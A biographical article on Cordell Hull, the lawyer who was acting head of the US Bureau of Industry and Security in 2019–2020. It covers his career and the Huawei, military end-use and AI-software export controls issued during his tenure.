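# Cordell Hull: lawyer and acting head of the US Bureau of Industry and Security, 2019 to 2020

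## Education, legal practice and the route to the Bureau of Industry and Security

Cordell A. Hull is an American lawyer who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as acting under secretary, without Senate confirmation, from November 2019 to December 2020. BIS is the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports of civilian technology with military uses. During that time the bureau tightened its controls on China. Hull had previously spent about a decade in private practice and several years on the staff of the House of Representatives. He later worked for the consultancy WestExec Advisors, Amazon Web Services and Samsung. He is not the Cordell Hull (1871–1955) who served as Franklin Roosevelt's secretary of state.

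### What the bureau does

BIS is a small agency given how much its rules cover. In a briefing book for the 2020 presidential transition team, the Department of Commerce counted 453 BIS employees among its roughly 41,000 staff. About 120 of the 453 worked in field offices outside Washington. The bureau's budget that year was $127.7 million. Its staff write, apply and enforce the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which set out what exports need government permission. The regulations deal mainly with dual-use items, which are products, software or know-how with both civilian and military uses. For instance, a machine tool that shapes car parts can often shape missile parts too. Most weapons fall under a separate State Department list.

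A dual-use licence is permission for a particular export, and most goods leave the country without one. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. BIS keeps the Commerce Control List, which covers sensitive items, and the Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom exports need a licence that the bureau often refuses. When an exporter applies, BIS seeks agreement from other departments before it decides. The rules cover software and technical knowledge as well as goods, and they still apply when a foreign buyer resells the item.

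The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) combines these tests. It requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. This requirement does not apply if the receiving company has its headquarters or its ultimate parent in the United States and meets certain reporting conditions.

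In August 2018, the year before Hull joined the Commerce Department, Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which gave BIS a permanent statute for export controls. The previous statute had lapsed in 2001, and successive presidents had kept the controls in force with emergency powers. Eric Hirschhorn (2019), who headed the bureau under President Obama, told a Senate committee that ECRA continued the department's existing powers over dual-use and lower-level military items and considerably expanded the tools of the bureau's enforcement office. Officials deciding on a licence must now also weigh the effect on the American defence industry.

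The most contested part of ECRA is section 1758, which requires the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security and to control their export. BIS officials took "emerging" to mean technology that nobody had yet developed commercially, and "foundational" to mean technology already in wide use but not subject to export controls. They found "foundational" much harder to define.

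A companion law, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), widened the range of deals covered by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of departments chaired by the Treasury that reviews foreign investments for security risk. Before 2018, CFIUS looked mainly at deals that gave a foreigner control of an American business. FIRRMA added some minority stakes, including stakes in companies that make "critical technologies", and some purchases of land near sensitive sites. Once BIS controls a technology as emerging or foundational, it also counts as critical for CFIUS, and a foreign investor in the company that makes it may face a review. BIS also takes part in CFIUS, advising on how a deal would affect export controls and defence suppliers.

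### Law practice and the House

Hull earned his bachelor's degree at the University of Minnesota and his law degree, with honors, at the Catholic University of America's Columbus School of Law in Washington. The fullest account of his career is *Cordell Hull*, a biography from the National Security Institute at George Mason University's law school, where he has taught. According to the biography, he began as an attorney in private practice, working on government investigations and litigation.

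Hull worked at the law firm Squire Patton Boggs from 2005 to 2014, according to his LinkedIn profile as cited in *Industry Welcomes New Acting BIS Under Secretary* (2019), an article in the trade newsletter Washington Tariff & Trade Letter (WTTL). The firm took that name only in 2014, when Squire Sanders merged with Patton Boggs, so he must have spent most of those years at one of the two older firms. The dates fit his official Department of Commerce biography, *Cordell A. Hull*, which says he practiced in Washington for a decade before entering government. No description of this work mentions export licensing, and he seems to have started working on the subject in Congress.

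In the House he was senior counsel to the Oversight Committee and general counsel to the Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, which supervises the American intelligence agencies. The exact dates of the two posts are not available. In November 2020, Reuters' *US Commerce Official Key to China Policy to Resign* reported that he had spent about six years in government, most of them in the House. He therefore probably started in about 2014, when he left the law firm, and he was at the Commerce Department by April 2019.

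Hull's intelligence committee post was the most relevant to his later work. As general counsel, he handled the legal side of the committee's work across the intelligence agencies. He was also its lead on legislation to reform export controls and CFIUS, which led to ECRA and FIRRMA. *Cordell A. Hull*, a short biography from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also lists export controls and investment screening among his responsibilities.

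It is unclear how much of either law is his work. The claim that he led for the committee appears in almost the same words in the National Security Institute's biography and in *Cordell Hull*, from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank, so Hull himself was probably the source for both. The intelligence committee did not have the main role in drafting either bill, because in the House export controls belong to the Foreign Affairs Committee and investment review to Financial Services. Its lead would have been one negotiator among several. He would still have known the drafts closely, and few people can have joined BIS with a better knowledge of what Congress had just asked it to do.

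In April 2019 Hull became a deputy general counsel at the Commerce Department, responsible for "special projects". He also performed the duties of the assistant secretary for legislative and intergovernmental affairs, the department's chief contact with Congress, where his work covered subjects including international trade, supply chains, economic development and commercial space. By late 2020 Anthony Foti was doing the legislative job, which according to the department included guiding its nominees through the Senate. If the office had the same scope in 2019, Hull may well have worked on the nomination whose troubles made his own appointment possible.

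### How the post came open

The president appoints the head of BIS with the Senate's consent, under the section of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) on the bureau's leadership (US Code, *Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security*, 2019). The post had been without a confirmed holder for about a year and a half when Hull took over.

Mira Ricardel, the bureau's last permanent head, served only from August 2017 to April 2018, when she left to become deputy national security adviser under John Bolton. FreightWaves' *BIS leader moving to National Security Council* reported that the White House had no successor to announce. In FreightWaves' *BIS pockmarked by vacancies*, Chris Gillis wrote that the bureau also had no chief counsel, acting officials in two other senior posts and two offices without a director.

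In early March 2019 the administration gave the duties of the BIS under secretary to Nazak Nikakhtar, a trade lawyer who already held a Senate-confirmed post elsewhere in the Commerce Department. President Trump nominated her as under secretary in April. At a Senate banking committee hearing in June, two senators said they could not advance her nomination until they had seen a report she had contributed to, which called car imports a threat to national security.

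On 29 August she gave up the acting duties and returned to her old post, but she did not withdraw as nominee. Neither she nor the department gave a reason. In Reuters' *Nominee to head U.S. export controls bureau gives up acting duties* (2019), a person familiar with the matter suggested that divisions inside the bureau had hampered her. She had a reputation as a China hawk whose security concerns often put her at odds with industry, although another person said she was very open to meeting companies. Both people were anonymous, and their remarks do not establish whether she gave up the acting duties by choice.

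For about the next two and a half months, BIS had no head of its own and reported to Karen Dunn Kelley, the deputy secretary of commerce, whose background was in investment management. "We're trying to get her up to speed," Matthew Borman, the career official in charge of export administration, told an advisory committee in late October, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Releasing Proposed Emerging Tech Controls in 'Next Few Weeks'* (2019). Hull took over in November.

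### What "acting" means

The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 governs who can temporarily fill posts that need Senate confirmation. By default, the absent officer's first assistant serves in an acting capacity. The president may instead choose an official whom the Senate has confirmed for another post, or a senior employee of the same agency. An acting official can generally serve for 210 days, but the act allows more time while a nomination is before the Senate.

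If an acting official stays past the time limit, the act nullifies only those later actions that the law reserves to the holder of that office alone. The Commerce Department had already had a case of overstaying. In its *Vacancy Act Violation Letter* (2006), GAO, Congress's audit office, found that one of the department's acting officials had served about two months too long in 2005. It found no evidence that he had used any reserved power in that time.

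Most powers can be delegated. The Congressional Research Service (2025) explained that some courts apply the act only to duties that an officer cannot delegate, and that a duty is likely to be delegable unless a statute or regulation expressly assigns it to that officer. On that reading, an agency can delegate nearly all the work of a vacant office without naming an acting officer, and the 210-day limit does not apply. Other courts have struck down such delegations for circumventing the act.

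Many officials in the Trump administration were described as "performing the non-exclusive duties of" a post. *Remarks by U.S. Commerce Secretary Wilbur L. Ross*, a speech to the bureau's annual conference in July 2019, uses this form for Nikakhtar's formal title in its heading, although the press usually called her acting under secretary. Hull's official title was acting under secretary. The department's transition book lists him that way, and on a neighbouring page it lists Lee Smith, the senior enforcement official, as performing the non-exclusive duties of an assistant secretary. The book has no biography for the bureau's third Senate-confirmed post, assistant secretary for export administration.

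Hull served for more than a year, well beyond 210 days, so his position presumably rested on either one of the act's extensions or delegated authority. His official biography gives the title but not the legal basis. The difference probably had little effect on the bureau's daily work, because ECRA describes the under secretary's task as carrying out functions that belong to the secretary of commerce, and Secretary Wilbur Ross was in office throughout. Hull did lack the standing that comes with a Senate vote, such as the 54–45 vote for a later under secretary that ExecutiveGov reported in *Jeffrey Kessler Confirmed as DOC Under Secretary for Industry, Security*.

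### The reception in November 2019

The newsletter WTTL reported on 25 November that Hull had arrived "without much fanfare" and compared the job to a seat in a game of musical chairs. It also treated the post as a sign of whether the government would finish an overhaul of export controls begun under Obama nine years earlier. One large part was still unfinished, the transfer of many firearms and much ammunition from State Department to BIS control. The final rules had gone to Congress only days before Hull started.

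The welcome for Hull that the newsletter's headline attributed to "industry" came from the gun trade. Lawrence Keane of the National Shooting Sports Foundation, the trade association for gun makers and sellers, looked forward to working with Hull to "smoothly implement the rules". Industry groups had opposed Nikakhtar, who had tried to stop or delay the firearms rules, according to the newsletter's sources. Keane's statement is therefore better evidence of relief at her departure than of any view about Hull, who had no public record on the firearms rules.

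By the end of August, companies had submitted more than 130 applications to sell to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms maker that BIS had put on the Entity List in May, and had received no answers. The bureau began approving some the month Hull arrived. The chip industry's association praised the approvals, but fifteen senators from both parties, including Chuck Schumer and Tom Cotton, wrote to the president on 21 November asking him to suspend them.

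The other file was section 1758, which concerned controls on emerging technologies. Commerce officials had been promising proposals "in weeks" since June, and at the end of October Borman was still saying the first controls would come within the "next few weeks". He acknowledged that some companies were thinking of moving research abroad because they did not know what the rules would cover. He tried to reassure them that the controls would name specific technologies and would not cover the whole of artificial intelligence, robotics or quantum computing.

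## The export controls issued during his year at the bureau

When Hull took over in November 2019, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was reviewing American companies' requests to sell to Huawei. It had much less authority over sales to Huawei from other countries. Over the next year, BIS wrote two rules on foreign-made chips for Huawei and another on military buyers in China, and it began to control one kind of AI software. Other officials signed these rules. The well-known listings of the surveillance firm Hikvision and the chipmaker SMIC fell just outside Hull's time in office.

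### The Huawei chip rules

BIS put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List on 16 May 2019, and added 46 more affiliates that August. Anyone sending these companies an item "subject to" the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) then needed a licence. American goods are subject to the regulations wherever they are. A foreign-made product was subject to them only if it contained more than a set share of controlled American content, or if it met the conditions of the existing foreign direct product rule. A direct product is something a company makes using particular technology or software, even if it contains nothing American. The existing rule applied mainly to products the United States already controlled on national security grounds, which left out most ordinary commercial chips.

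HiSilicon, Huawei's chip subsidiary, designed phone chips with American software. A foundry in Taiwan, a factory that produces chips to other companies' designs, made them partly with American machines. After the 2019 listing, the foundry could still deliver these chips to Huawei without a licence if they contained little American content. Hull (2023) explained in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that suppliers could get around the listing by moving production offshore.

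On 15 May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule, for Huawei and its listed affiliates only. Under the text in the Federal Register (2020), a chip design became subject to the EAR if HiSilicon produced it with specified American software, and the finished chip was covered too. The Taiwanese foundry now needed a licence to send Huawei a chip that HiSilicon had designed, if any equipment essential to making or testing it was a direct product of specified American technology. A machine built outside the United States with American know-how could count. BIS would review licence applications with a presumption of denial.

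The foundry needed a licence only if it knew that the chip was going to Huawei, but the regulations treat awareness of a high probability as knowledge. If it had started making the chip before 15 May, it could deliver it without a licence until 14 September. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List* described this grace period as a way to spare foreign foundries immediate economic harm.

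The May rule still depended on who had designed the chip, so the same foundry could use the same machines to make an independent company's chip and sell it to Huawei without a licence. One company told BIS that chip firms rarely develop products alone, and asked the bureau to exclude items that Huawei had not wholly or mainly designed. Other comments pointed out ways Huawei could keep buying foreign chips made with American technology. These gaps also put American chipmakers at a disadvantage, because they needed a licence to sell Huawei comparable products.

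BIS dropped the design test on 17 August 2020. Its new rule, *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), requires a foreign company to get a licence if its product depends on the specified American technology and will go into any part or equipment that Huawei makes, buys or orders. The company also needs a licence for such a product if Huawei takes part in the sale, for instance as purchaser or end user. The Taiwanese foundry therefore still needed a licence to supply the HiSilicon chip or any substitute designed by somebody else. It needed one even to sell the chip to a third company if it knew that company would build it into a component for Huawei. The law firm ArentFox Schiff concluded in *BIS Expands the Huawei Foreign Direct Product Rule* that the change covered a wide range of off-the-shelf products.

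An industry association asked BIS to exempt types of chip that had been on the market since 2011 or earlier, which it considered much less important for security. BIS refused because it wanted to review every transaction, but it softened the licensing policy for some less advanced products. It would consider applications case by case if the foreign-made item could support only telecoms equipment below the 5G level.

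The August rule also added 38 Huawei affiliates in 21 countries to the Entity List and ended a temporary general licence that BIS had created in May 2019. That licence had let companies keep existing Huawei networks running and support phones already in use. American phone companies and trade associations wanted to keep it, especially for rural areas, where some commenters said up to a quarter of carriers used Huawei equipment. BIS kept only a narrow permission to share information with Huawei about security flaws in its equipment.

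### Britain's reversal and the limits of the rules

The May rule soon changed British policy on Huawei. In January 2020 the British government had decided to keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of its 5G network but allow it up to 35 per cent of the access network, which connects phones to masts. On 14 July the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered operators to remove their existing equipment by the end of 2027. The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* attributed the decision to the new US sanctions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had concluded that Huawei would have to reorganise its supply chain around components that the centre did not trust enough.

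Britain also had political reasons to act. *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei's 5G equipment* (Meyer, 2020) described the ban as a concession to pressure from Washington and from many members of the ruling Conservative Party. Still, British experts had warned in January that further sanctions could change their assessment, and the May rule was such a sanction. Their warning is good evidence that the rule mattered, even if it was not the only cause. Britain acted a month before the broader August rule, so that rule had no part in the decision.

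The May version relieved American chipmakers. Export Compliance Daily reported that John Neuffer, the president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, worried about supply chain disruption but thought the rule less damaging to American companies than the very broad approaches officials had considered earlier. Three months later the department adopted a much broader rule.

The schedule gave Huawei time to stockpile chips. It had almost four months to take delivery of chips it had designed if foundries had started making them before the May rule. Until mid-August it could also buy chips that other companies had designed.

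Huawei's suppliers could also still obtain licences. At a House hearing in May 2023, Representative Brian Mast said that BIS had approved licences worth $60 billion for sales to Huawei and $40 billion for sales to SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021. He said the bureau had refused less than 1 per cent of applications for the two companies. His figures appear in *Biden's China Bans*, an article by the Coalition for Prosperous America, which represents domestic producers and favours tighter controls. Most of those six months fell after Hull had left. A licence's value is also the most a supplier may ship, and actual shipments can be far smaller. Even so, approvals on that scale show that the presumption of denial did not amount to an embargo.

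### Military end users

On 28 April 2020, before the first Huawei chip rule, BIS published a rule on exports to foreign armed forces. Since 2007, exporters had needed a licence for certain items they knew were for a military end use in China, such as building or developing weapons. That requirement did not cover sales to the Chinese military for other purposes. BIS had controlled exports for military uses and to military users in Russia and Venezuela since 2014.

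The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use* (2020) extended the controls on military users to China from 29 June. It added 17 categories of product, including electronics, telecoms equipment, sensors and lasers, and set a presumption of denial for licence applications. It also widened the definition of military end use so that helping to install, maintain or repair a military item was enough to qualify. A civilian part could therefore require a licence even if a Chinese company needed it only to repair a military aircraft. Exporters also had to file shipment data for nearly all goods going to China, Russia or Venezuela, including many shipments worth less than $2,500 that had previously been exempt.

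Exporters found it hard to tell who counted as a military end user. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, China has been removing barriers between its civilian and military sectors, and BIS warned that companies would have to check Chinese customers more carefully. The bureau did not expect many more license applications. It had received only two or three a year under the old rules, and it thought exporters had not applied because they expected a refusal. The new rule probably also led companies to give up doubtful sales without applying.

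On 23 December 2020, nearly three weeks after Hull's last day, BIS published a Military End-User List to help exporters. The first version named 102 organisations, 57 of them Chinese, including the state-owned aerospace company Aviation Industry Corporation of China. The list was not exhaustive, so exporters still had to investigate customers who were not on it.

Work on the April rule seems to have started long before he arrived. The department's docket numbers normally begin with a date, and this rule's begins with 180212, so officials probably opened the file in February 2018.

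### Additions to the Entity List

BIS once used the Entity List mainly against front companies and people involved in weapons proliferation. By 2020 it was also using the list against large Chinese companies and in response to human rights abuses. On 5 June and 22 July 2020 it published listings connected with the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The July listings included Beijing Liuhe BGI, a subsidiary of the Chinese genomics company BGI, for genetic analysis that the bureau linked to the repression. On 27 August it published listings over Chinese activities in the South China Sea.

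BIS published the Hikvision listing on 9 October 2019, the month before Hull took over. Reuters, in its report on his resignation, mistakenly included Hikvision among the companies that the department blacklisted during his tenure over the treatment of Uyghurs. The mistake is easy to make because the listings of June and July 2020 continued the same policy.

The listing of SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, also fell outside Hull's tenure, in this case after he had left. BIS published it on 22 December 2020, citing the company's support for China's military modernisation. Officials may well have discussed the listing while Hull was still there.

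The End-User Review Committee, not the head of BIS alone, decides which companies to list. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes members from the State, Defense and Energy departments and sometimes the Treasury. It can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one or change its entry, so a single department can keep a company on the list.

### Satellite imagery and emerging technologies

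The control on AI software was much narrower than the Huawei rules. It took effect on 6 January 2020 and covered software for finding objects in satellite images and other geospatial data. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence to export the software anywhere except Canada. The only licence exception was for certain exports by or to the US government.

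The definition describes a program for training a deep convolutional neural network, a system that learns to recognise patterns in images. The user marks examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house, and the program also collects examples that do not show it. The program adjusts the images of the object for differences in scale, colour and rotation, trains the network on both sets of examples, and then uses it to find the same kind of object in other images. The control applied only to products that did all of these things, so it did not cover most image-recognition software or AI in general.

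BIS placed the software in a temporary category for items that may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage. BIS needs the agreement of the Defense and State departments to use this category. A classification lasts one year unless BIS extends it, and meanwhile the government must ask other countries to adopt the same control. American officials planned to take the proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. A year later the software still had only its temporary classification, which BIS extended to 6 January 2022, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Extends Temporary Export Controls on Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Software* (2021).

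The imagery software was also an exception because BIS controlled it without waiting for other countries. For most emerging technologies, the bureau sought international agreement first. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) directed it to work with allies, and there was also a commercial reason to do so. If only the United States controls a technology, companies may move their research abroad, and foreign competitors may take their customers. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2020) suggested that this approach partly explained the delay in issuing controls. BIS had asked for public advice in November 2018 on 14 broad fields, including AI, quantum technology and robotics. It did not publish six controls agreed at Wassenaar until 5 October 2020, ten months after the group's meeting.

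Many in Congress thought this was too slow. On 6 August 2020 the Republican senators Thom Tillis, Marco Rubio and John Cornyn introduced a bill to let the chair of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) and one other member designate technologies without waiting for BIS. In September the House Republicans' China Task Force complained that the lack of a complete list was holding back both ECRA and CFIUS's new powers, which depended partly on that list.

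The U.S. Department of Commerce replied in October with *Secretary Ross Highlights Commerce Actions Supporting Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies*, which reported that BIS had controlled 37 emerging technologies since ECRA became law. Of these, 24 were chemicals that can serve as ingredients for chemical weapons. BIS added them in June 2020, along with a type of chamber for growing biological material, after agreement in the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological items. It had added five others, including post-quantum cryptography, in May 2019, before Hull joined the bureau.

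That leaves 32 from his year, and only eight excluding the chemicals: the imagery software, the chambers and the six Wassenaar items. Some of the eight were important, including technology for finishing the wafers used in 5-nanometre chips, then among the most advanced, and software for designing the masks that print the finest circuits. But the critics had complained about gaps in the list, and adding mostly chemicals did little to address that complaint. The bureau had done even less on foundational technologies, the ones already in wide use. It asked for public comments on 27 August 2020 and accepted them until 9 November, less than a month before Hull left.

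### What Hull decided himself

Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross signed the May 2020 Huawei rule. Matthew Borman, a career official, signed the August rule and the military end-user rule. Richard Ashooh, then the assistant secretary for export administration, signed the imagery rule in December 2019, a month after Hull arrived. The person who signs a rule is not necessarily the one who shaped it, and as head of the bureau Hull would normally have overseen all four. Reuters credited him with helping to craft policy on exports to China, and he has described his role as working with colleagues in other departments to carry out ECRA.

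Officials senior to Hull may have made at least one important decision. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Introduces Significant Restrictions on U.S. Exports to China, Russia, and Venezuela* cited reports that officials at a Cabinet meeting had agreed to tighten the foreign direct product rule before BIS issued its May version. Reuters mentioned Hull's work with CFIUS, which investigated the Chinese-owned video app TikTok, but did not describe any role he had in that case.

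The decision most likely to have been Hull's own came in an enforcement case against Nordic Maritime, a Singaporean company accused of violating controls on exports to Iran. A company that loses before one of the bureau's administrative judges must appeal to the under secretary before it can go to court. In March 2020 the under secretary sent part of the case back to the judge, and later that year he issued a final decision. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *In the Matters of Nordic Maritime Pte. Ltd. and Morten Innhaug*, the company had knowingly exported highly controlled equipment and then misled investigators. The under secretary upheld the full $31.4 million penalty, according to Steptoe's *BIS Undersecretary Affirms USD 31.4 Million Penalty on Singaporean Company*. Hull was acting under secretary throughout, so he almost certainly decided the case.

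### Resignation

Ashooh, known to colleagues and industry as a moderating voice on China, resigned in July 2020. On 17 November, Freifeld (2020) reported in *Trump supporter hired for Commerce Department post* that Corey Stewart, a trade lawyer and former Senate candidate, had received a senior post above Borman. Her anonymous sources expected Stewart to push through tougher China policies before President Trump left office. William Reinsch, a former head of the bureau, called the hiring "peculiar" because the position had not existed before.

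News of Hull's resignation came two days later. Neither Reuters nor Export Compliance Daily's *Head of BIS to Leave Next Month* connected it with Stewart's appointment. Hull was leaving shortly before a change of administration, as political appointees often do. In a statement on 19 November, he thanked Ross and said he was proud of the bureau's work on national security. He said he was leaving to find "the next challenge in the private sector". His last day was 4 December.

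## Work for WestExec, Amazon Web Services and Samsung

After leaving BIS in December 2020, Hull became a principal at the consultancy WestExec Advisors, then ran trade policy at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. By April 2026 he was in charge of Samsung's government relations in the United States and Canada. Successive versions of his biography give only rough dates for these jobs, and none mentions a return to a law firm.

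### WestExec and the fellowships

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, listed Hull as a principal at WestExec for an event that apparently took place in 2022. He still held the post in April 2023, when he testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. It is unclear when he joined the firm or what he did in the months after he left government.

WestExec advises companies on how politics and government policy may affect their business. The critical watchdog site InfluenceWatch noted that the firm's founders included Antony Blinken and Michèle Flournoy, who had held senior posts at the State and Defense departments under President Obama. Hull had served under President Trump, so he brought the firm contacts and experience from the other party. The firm has kept hiring people with similar backgrounds. In June 2026 it announced that Will Turner had joined.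 He had been acting assistant secretary of commerce for legislative and intergovernmental affairs, a job whose duties Hull performed in 2019.

Export controls gave firms like WestExec plenty to advise on, because the rules BIS issued in 2020 left companies to judge whether a Chinese customer supported the military or whether a chip would end up in a Huawei product. None of Hull's biographies names the clients he advised. The later ones omit WestExec, and the National Security Institute's current version could easily give the impression that he went straight from government to Amazon.

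He held several part-time posts alongside these jobs. While at WestExec he was a global fellow at the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, where he worked on supply chains for semiconductors and critical minerals. He also worked with the Atlantic Council's GeoTech Center and lectured at the University of Virginia. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) has a page about him but does not describe any post there. At George Mason University he was a visiting fellow of the National Security Institute and later an adjunct professor at the law school. By April 2026 he was also a senior fellow at the Strauss Center, in its program on technology, security and global affairs.

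### Amazon and the AI diffusion rule

Hull was head of trade and economic security policy at AWS by April 2025. The National Security Institute still listed him in that job in November 2025, though such pages are often out of date.

AWS rents out computing power from data centres in many countries. Export rules affect it because sending chips abroad for those data centres can require a licence. But BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Until BIS narrowed this exemption in November 2026, the rules therefore affected where a cloud company could build data centres more than which customers it could serve.

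The AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have limited building almost everywhere. It sorted countries into three tiers. The first contained the United States and 18 close allies, which could buy advanced chips fairly freely. Most of the world was in the second and faced a cap. The third contained China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo, for which licences would be nearly impossible to get.

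Each second-tier country could import chips with the combined power of roughly 50,000 H100s, the Nvidia processor then commonly used as a measure of AI computing power. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, explained two ways to import more. A buyer could order up to about 1,700 H100s' worth without a licence, and the order did not count towards the national cap. A company that wanted far more could apply to become a "validated end user", which meant accepting security requirements and US government oversight.

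Cloud companies from the first tier could apply for a universal version of this status, which would let them build data centres across the second tier without a separate licence for each shipment. Companies with the universal status could place no more than a quarter of their computing power outside the first tier and no more than 7 per cent in any one second-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have put up to 70,000 in a single second-tier country, which was more than that country's entire cap.

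The rule would have made it harder for a company like Amazon to expand abroad and added to its paperwork, but it would also have given large American cloud companies a route into second-tier markets that local rivals would have found harder to use. The CSIS analysis cast doubt on BIS's ability to administer the caps. The bureau would have needed an up-to-date count of the chips in every country, and companies would probably have applied before they had firm orders to reserve part of the quota.

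The government dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would burden American companies and harm diplomatic relations by relegating dozens of countries to "second-tier status". The bureau's head told enforcement staff not to apply the rule.

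That announcement did not repeal the rule, which was still in the Code of Federal Regulations a year later, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). GAO decided that the promise not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. BIS formally removed most of the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, including its control on model weights (the numbers that a trained AI system runs on), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

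Hull does not seem to have commented publicly on the diffusion rule. The subject was part of his job at AWS, but he may not yet have joined the company when the rule came out, and Amazon's position on the rule is not evidence of his own.

### Samsung

Hull had moved to Samsung by April 2026, when the Strauss Center listed him as executive vice president and head of US public affairs. His AWS title was still online in November 2025, so he probably changed jobs that winter. The National Security Institute gave the same Samsung title in June 2026, and there is no sign that he has left.

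Hull's job at Samsung closely resembles one that Mark Lippert, President Obama's ambassador to South Korea, took up in March 2022. Lippert was responsible for relations with the US government, Congress and industry, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Hires Former US Ambassador to Korea Lippert*. In March 2025 the South Korean newspaper DongA Ilbo, citing unnamed industry sources, reported that Lippert was expected to resign and that Samsung wanted a successor with ties to the Trump administration and the Republican Party. Jin and Lee relayed the report for Reuters in *Samsung seeking US public affairs head with Trump ties, newspaper says*, and Samsung declined to comment. Hull's background fits the description, but the report did not mention him and does not establish why Samsung hired him months later.

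American export rules affect Samsung's chip business in two main places: its memory factory in the Chinese city of Xi'an, and its foundry business.

The Xi'an factory depends partly on American machines. Samsung could once bring them in under a standing authorisation, but BIS withdrew it at the end of 2025. Samsung and SK Hynix, another South Korean chipmaker, now need a new licence each year to install American equipment in China. Both are upgrading their Chinese plants to make more advanced memory chips, partly because of demand from AI, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), which cited Reuters. Samsung told Reuters that it was working closely with Washington on the upgrade. One-year licences make the investment risky because a chip factory takes years to plan and refit.

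SK Hynix recently faced this risk when US officials held up approval for equipment it needed to expand its plant in Dalian, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). The delay complicated the company's plans for new memory plants in New York, a potential investment of $45 billion according to *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026). Samsung is also building factories in the United States, so its head of public affairs has to deal with a government that wants Samsung's investment and can refuse it licences.

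The foundry business has a different problem, because in January 2025 BIS told foundries to presume that any advanced logic chip (a processor made with 16-nanometre technology or better) was a restricted AI chip. A foundry could rebut the presumption with reliable evidence about the chip's computing power. For example, an approved packaging company, which encloses and tests finished chips, could confirm that the chip had too few transistors to be restricted. Chinese designers could not obtain approved status, but they could order chips through this route.

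BIS largely closed the route for them in November 2026. Within days, Samsung and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC had suspended some shipments to Chinese customers while they applied for licences, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Samsung leadership shake-up names new memory and mobile chiefs* (Popa, 2026). The Samsung customers named were Baidu's AI chip unit and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, according to the South Korean news site iNews24 (Park, 2026). The halt did not cover everything these two customers buy, and its size was unconfirmed. Some smartphone chips now need a licence too. An industry source expected Washington to grant those licences but warned that the wait alone could seriously disrupt production.

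### The rules on former officials

Federal law did not stop Hull from taking any of these jobs. Section 207 of the federal criminal code restricts what former officials may do for a new employer, mainly by limiting their contact with the government. An official who worked personally and substantially on a matter involving particular parties, such as one company's licence application or an enforcement case, may never represent anyone else before the government on that matter. For matters that were only under the official's responsibility in the last year of service, the ban lasts two years.

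Senior officials also face a one-year ban on contacting their old agency to influence its decisions on someone else's behalf. This ban almost certainly applied to Hull because of his rank, and it would have ended in December 2021. The two-year ban would have ended a year later, before his first known appearance at AWS. Neither ban prevented him from advising clients, as long as he kept official secrets and did not approach the government for them. A consultancy such as WestExec could therefore have used his knowledge from the start. The lifetime ban still applies, but it generally does not cover broad regulations, so he may normally argue for changes to rules of the kind he once oversaw.

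Hull was also briefly subject to a stricter pledge. A 2017 order by President Trump required his appointees to promise not to lobby their former agencies for five years. This would have restricted Hull's lobbying of the Commerce Department until December 2025, probably for most or all of his time at Amazon. Trump revoked the order and released former appointees from the pledge as he left office in January 2021, less than seven weeks after Hull left government.

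It is less clear whether Hull lobbies in the legal sense. Companies that lobby the federal government must name their lobbyists in quarterly reports, but an employee generally counts as one only if lobbying is at least a fifth of his work for them over three months. The head of a public affairs office can direct a lobbying campaign without meeting that test. None of Hull's biographies describes him as a registered lobbyist.

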